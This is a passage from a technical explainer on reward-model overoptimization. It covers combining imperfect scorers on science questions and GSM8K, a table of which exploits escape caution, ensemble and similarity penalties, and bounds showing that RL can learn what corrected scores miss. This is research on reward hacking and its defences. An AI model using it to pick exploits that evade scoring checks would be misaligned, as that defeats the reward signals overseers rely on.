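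The researchers first tested this on multiple-choice science questions with images. The model was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled an answer and 66.1% when it always chose its most likely answer. An artificial proxy favored the right option at a rate they could vary. The tuned combination was generally more accurate than the model or the proxy alone. With a nearly useless proxy and no negative weights, accuracy returned to about the level of the model alone. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, a negative β exploited its mistakes by counting its preference for an option against that option. But each question had at most five options, so this tests how well the rule combines two imperfect signals, not how it handles rare exploits in a large search.

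They then tested a version with several scorers on GSM8K. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers, and all four scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. The tuned combination usually beat best-of-n with any single scorer or with the sum of all four scores, and it improved more steadily as n grew. When the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote the answers, every method helped only slightly.

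Part of the gain came from using a stronger model as the scorer. When Gemma-3-1B generated the answers, the tuning gave Phi's score a weight of 33.9 and Gemma's own score almost none. Accuracy stayed below the 81.5% that Phi achieves when it generates a single answer itself, so a user with access to both models would do better to use Phi directly.

### What escapes the penalty and what it punishes

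Each correction relies on a sign of trouble that some exploits don't show and some good answers do.

| Method | Bad answers that escape | Good answers that lose |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Exploits with familiar features | Correct answers in an unfamiliar style |
| Ensemble disagreement | Exploits that fool every member | Answers that only some members recognize as good |
| Similarity bonus | Mistakes the model often makes | Correct answers the model rarely finds |
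| Temper and tilt, with α above 1 | Exploits the model finds likely | Improbable correct answers |

Typical-looking exploits are especially a problem for a model that has already trained against the same scorer. If 5% of the model's answers contain an exploit, a caution network trained on 5,000 of the model's answers will have about 250 examples of it. The network will probably learn to predict the exploit's features, so the penalty will be small. Training the network on answers from the original model avoids this, but the network may then also penalize real improvements.

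The penalty for good but unusual answers can be large on hard problems. Suppose 95% of a model's answers make the same mistake and 5% are correct. Two answers of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and two of different kinds have a similarity of 0.5. The average similarity is then 0.88 for a wrong answer and 0.52 for a correct one. With β = 20, the value Jinnai and colleagues chose by tuning for the OASST reward model, a correct answer would have to outscore the wrong ones by more than 7.2 points to be selected.

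### Searching against the corrected score

The corrected score is a new proxy, and best-of-n selects for its errors too. For a given n, the correction changes which answers are selected but leaves the formula for KL divergence and the cap of n on the density ratio unchanged. As n grows, the selected answers are increasingly those that the reward model overrates and whose scores the penalty does not lower enough.

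With more accurate scores, a search can draw more samples before the winner's score overstates its quality by a given amount. Afrin and Shihab show that if judges' errors have sufficiently light tails, this overstatement averages at most about √(2·v·log n) for n samples, where v is the variance of the judges' combined error. They leave out any constant error that affects all answers to a prompt equally. With five judges and a correlation of 0.56, v is about 65% of one judge's error variance, so the bound for five judges at about 1,200 samples is the same as for one judge at 100.

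The bound extends to searches that adapt to earlier scores only if the errors still satisfy the same assumptions given everything the search has already found. Revision, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can all break this condition by learning what the corrected score misses. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the minimum and the variance penalty each prevented any visible decline under best-of-n, but under reinforcement learning they did so only when combined with a small KL penalty.

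Detecting the remaining errors requires evidence from outside the scorers, such as correct answers or human judgments. Another reward model may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that they had kept out of their ensembles. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor guide to quality on those prompts.

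Even with correct answers, a guarantee can take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on the remaining error that holds with high probability, but with 80 pairs of labeled answers it was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.
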